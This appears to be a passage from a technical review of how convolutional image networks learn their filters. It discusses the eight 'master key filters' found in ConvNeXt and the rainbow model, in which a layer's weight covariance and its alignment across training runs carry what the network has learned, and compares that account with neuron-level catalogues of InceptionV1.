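| Network | Number of filters | Original | Eight chosen shapes | Eight random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 73.1 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 76.7 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 0.1 |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 76.0 | 1.0 |

The HorNet result is the most informative because the search never used that network. A loss of 3 to 7 points also shows that the trained networks rely on details the eight shapes miss. Those details are evidently unnecessary, because ConvNeXtV2 Tiny lost almost nothing when trained with the eight shapes frozen from the start.

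The eight "master key filters" have simple shapes. The last four resemble two first derivatives, a spot with a surround, and a narrow Gaussian. Babaiee and colleagues compare the first four to central differences, but one of those four filters has 88 per cent of its energy on a single pixel next to the centre, so it does little more than copy that pixel.

On small datasets, the frozen shapes did better than learned filters. Trained on 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs, the small network ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4 per cent accuracy with the eight shapes, 56.0 per cent with filters transferred from ImageNet, and 36.3 per cent with filters learned from those photographs. Fixed wavelets had a similar advantage when training images were scarce.

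*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* finds that Gaussian derivatives adapted to the pixel grid also model the ConvNeXt filters well in higher layers, although the theory had previously justified them only for the first layer. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, report that deep depthwise filters stay general rather than specializing in certain classes. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that depthwise filters in layers that shrink the grid usually resemble Gaussian blurs. Training thus produces some of the smoothing before subsampling that a scattering transform has by design, but the one-pixel tests show that this smoothing is often not enough.

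These results support the model's use of a few fixed spatial filters at every layer, but they provide little evidence about symmetries between channels. Horizontal and vertical derivatives are rotated copies of each other, but whether a network uses this relationship depends on the 1×1 weights that mix their outputs, which none of these studies of filter shapes analysed.

### Covariance and alignment

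Guth, Ménard, Mallat and colleagues (2023) studied the mixing weights directly in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. Their main test case was the learned scattering network, where the mixing weights are the only part before the classifier that training changes. They use "neuron" to mean one output channel of a mixing layer, together with its list of weights.

Two training runs from different random starting values produce different weights, and usually no neuron in one network exactly matches a neuron in the other. The rainbow model treats the neurons of a layer as random draws from one distribution. In a wide layer, the inner product of the activations (output values) for two images is then an average over many draws, so it is nearly the same in both networks. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

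For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and an image gives the activations (5, 0) in network A and (3, −4) in network B. The rotation from A to B sends (a, b) to (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b). A neuron in the next layer of A has weights (2, 0), so its weighted sum is 10. In B, the same weights would give 6. If the weights are rotated too, they become (1.2, −1.6), and the sum is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 again. To keep the sum the same, each layer's weights have to rotate with the activations they receive, which is called alignment.

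The covariance describes the whole population of neurons in a layer. It is a matrix that contains the average product of each pair of weights. Suppose all neurons in A have weights of the form (w, 0) and the average of w² is 4. The covariances are then

C_A = [4, 0; 0, 0] and C_B = [1.44, −1.92; −1.92, 2.56],

with semicolons separating the rows. Both matrices have rank one, because all the weights lie along a single direction. In A this direction is the first channel. In B it is a mixture of both channels, so inspecting B's channels one at a time would suggest that both matter separately, when the layer uses only one combination of them.

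If the distribution is also Gaussian with mean zero, the covariance specifies it completely. The weights of a layer are then

W = G C^(1/2),

where G contains independent standard normal numbers and C^(1/2) is the matrix square root. In network A, this gives each new neuron the weights (2g, 0), with g drawn at random. Training would matter only through C.

Guth and colleagues prove that networks built this way converge to one fixed function as they get wider. If the variance of the activations along the m-th principal direction falls like m^(−α), the squared error after aligning one layer falls at least as fast as d^(−η), where d is the width and η = (α − 1)/(2(2α − 1)). In their trained networks, α was close to 1, so η was close to 0 and the bound barely falls with width, but the measured error still fell as width increased.

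### What the trained covariances contain

The covariances had low rank in practice. In a scattering network with three hidden layers, projecting the weights of a 128-channel layer onto about 30 directions did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other directions looked like randomness left over from initialization.

Labels only partly determined these directions. In the early layers of a network with seven hidden layers, the main directions of variation in a layer's input, which can be computed without labels, were nearly as good as the learned directions, but they were less good in deeper layers.

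To test whether the covariances are sufficient, Guth and colleagues estimated them from one trained seven-layer network and used them to sample new networks. They drew random weights layer by layer, aligning each layer with the trained network before drawing the next. At the largest width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Network | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92 |
| Sampled, with the trained classifier aligned to it | 85 |
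| Sampled, with a retrained classifier | 89 |

Guth and colleagues call this performance comparable, which seems generous because the network makes nearly twice as many errors before its classifier is retrained. They stress that most methods with fixed features stay below 83 per cent accuracy, but they also cite an untrained kernel that reaches 90 per cent. Narrower sampled networks performed worse.

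The training process gives a more direct reason to think that single neurons carry little of what the network learns. Along each learned direction, training multiplied every neuron's weight by roughly the same factor, so a neuron that started with twice the weight of another still had about twice the weight at the end. Training determined the factor for each direction, but the differences between neurons came mostly from their random starting values.

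The Gaussian description is only approximate. After Guth and colleagues removed the effect of the covariance, 2 per cent of the eigenvalues in layer 2 and 8 per cent in layer 6 still fell outside the range expected for random weights. On ImageNet, the Gaussian model was inadequate at the widths people use in practice.

The Gaussian description of the weights also depends on the fixed wavelets. If a single Gaussian distribution covered stripes in every direction, a typical draw would mix all the directions and look like noise, whereas ordinary networks learn clean stripes in their first layer. The tight clusters of depthwise filters are just as far from Gaussian.

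### Neurons or subspaces

In the InceptionV1 catalogue, individual channels have meaning, whereas in the rainbow account the meaning lies in the subspace along which a layer's weights vary, and one can redraw all the neurons at random without losing much. It is hard to believe that this holds for InceptionV1, because its curve detectors would then be an accident of one training run, yet Olah and colleagues found at least some transformed copies in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

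The two accounts are based on different networks. Olah and colleagues worked mainly on InceptionV1, which learns its spatial filters and has to recognise 1,000 classes. Guth and colleagues successfully sampled new weights only for wide scattering networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They also examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but only to compare activations between training runs and measure the spectrum of the weights. In most layers, activations from different runs became more alike as the network was widened, but in the last few layers the error after alignment was still about as large as the activations themselves.

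Both accounts could therefore be right about their own networks. A wide network with an easy task may work without specialised neurons, while a harder task may require some. Guth and colleagues mention the specialised neurons found in ImageNet networks and suggest using a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one. Each component would be a family of similar neurons, which would bring the rainbow account closer to the catalogue. Neither group applied its method to the other's network, so this reconciliation remains a guess.

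The subspaces may be linked to symmetry, but so far only in theory. Guth and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network is equivariant to a group of transformations, such as rotations, if every layer's weight distribution stays the same under that group. For Gaussian weights, it is enough that each covariance commutes with the group, meaning that the covariance and a transformation can be applied in either order with the same result. This requirement is looser than the one in Mallat's 2016 framework, because a neuron needs no exact rotated copy as long as rotated versions of its weights are equally likely.

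They did not check whether the covariances of trained networks have this property for rotations or any other known symmetry, so it is unclear what the 30 or so useful directions represent. Such a check looks feasible in the first mixing layer, where the channels are wavelet outputs with known directions and mirroring the image swaps some of these channels. Mirror symmetry would be a better candidate than rotation, since most photographs in CIFAR-10 are upright.
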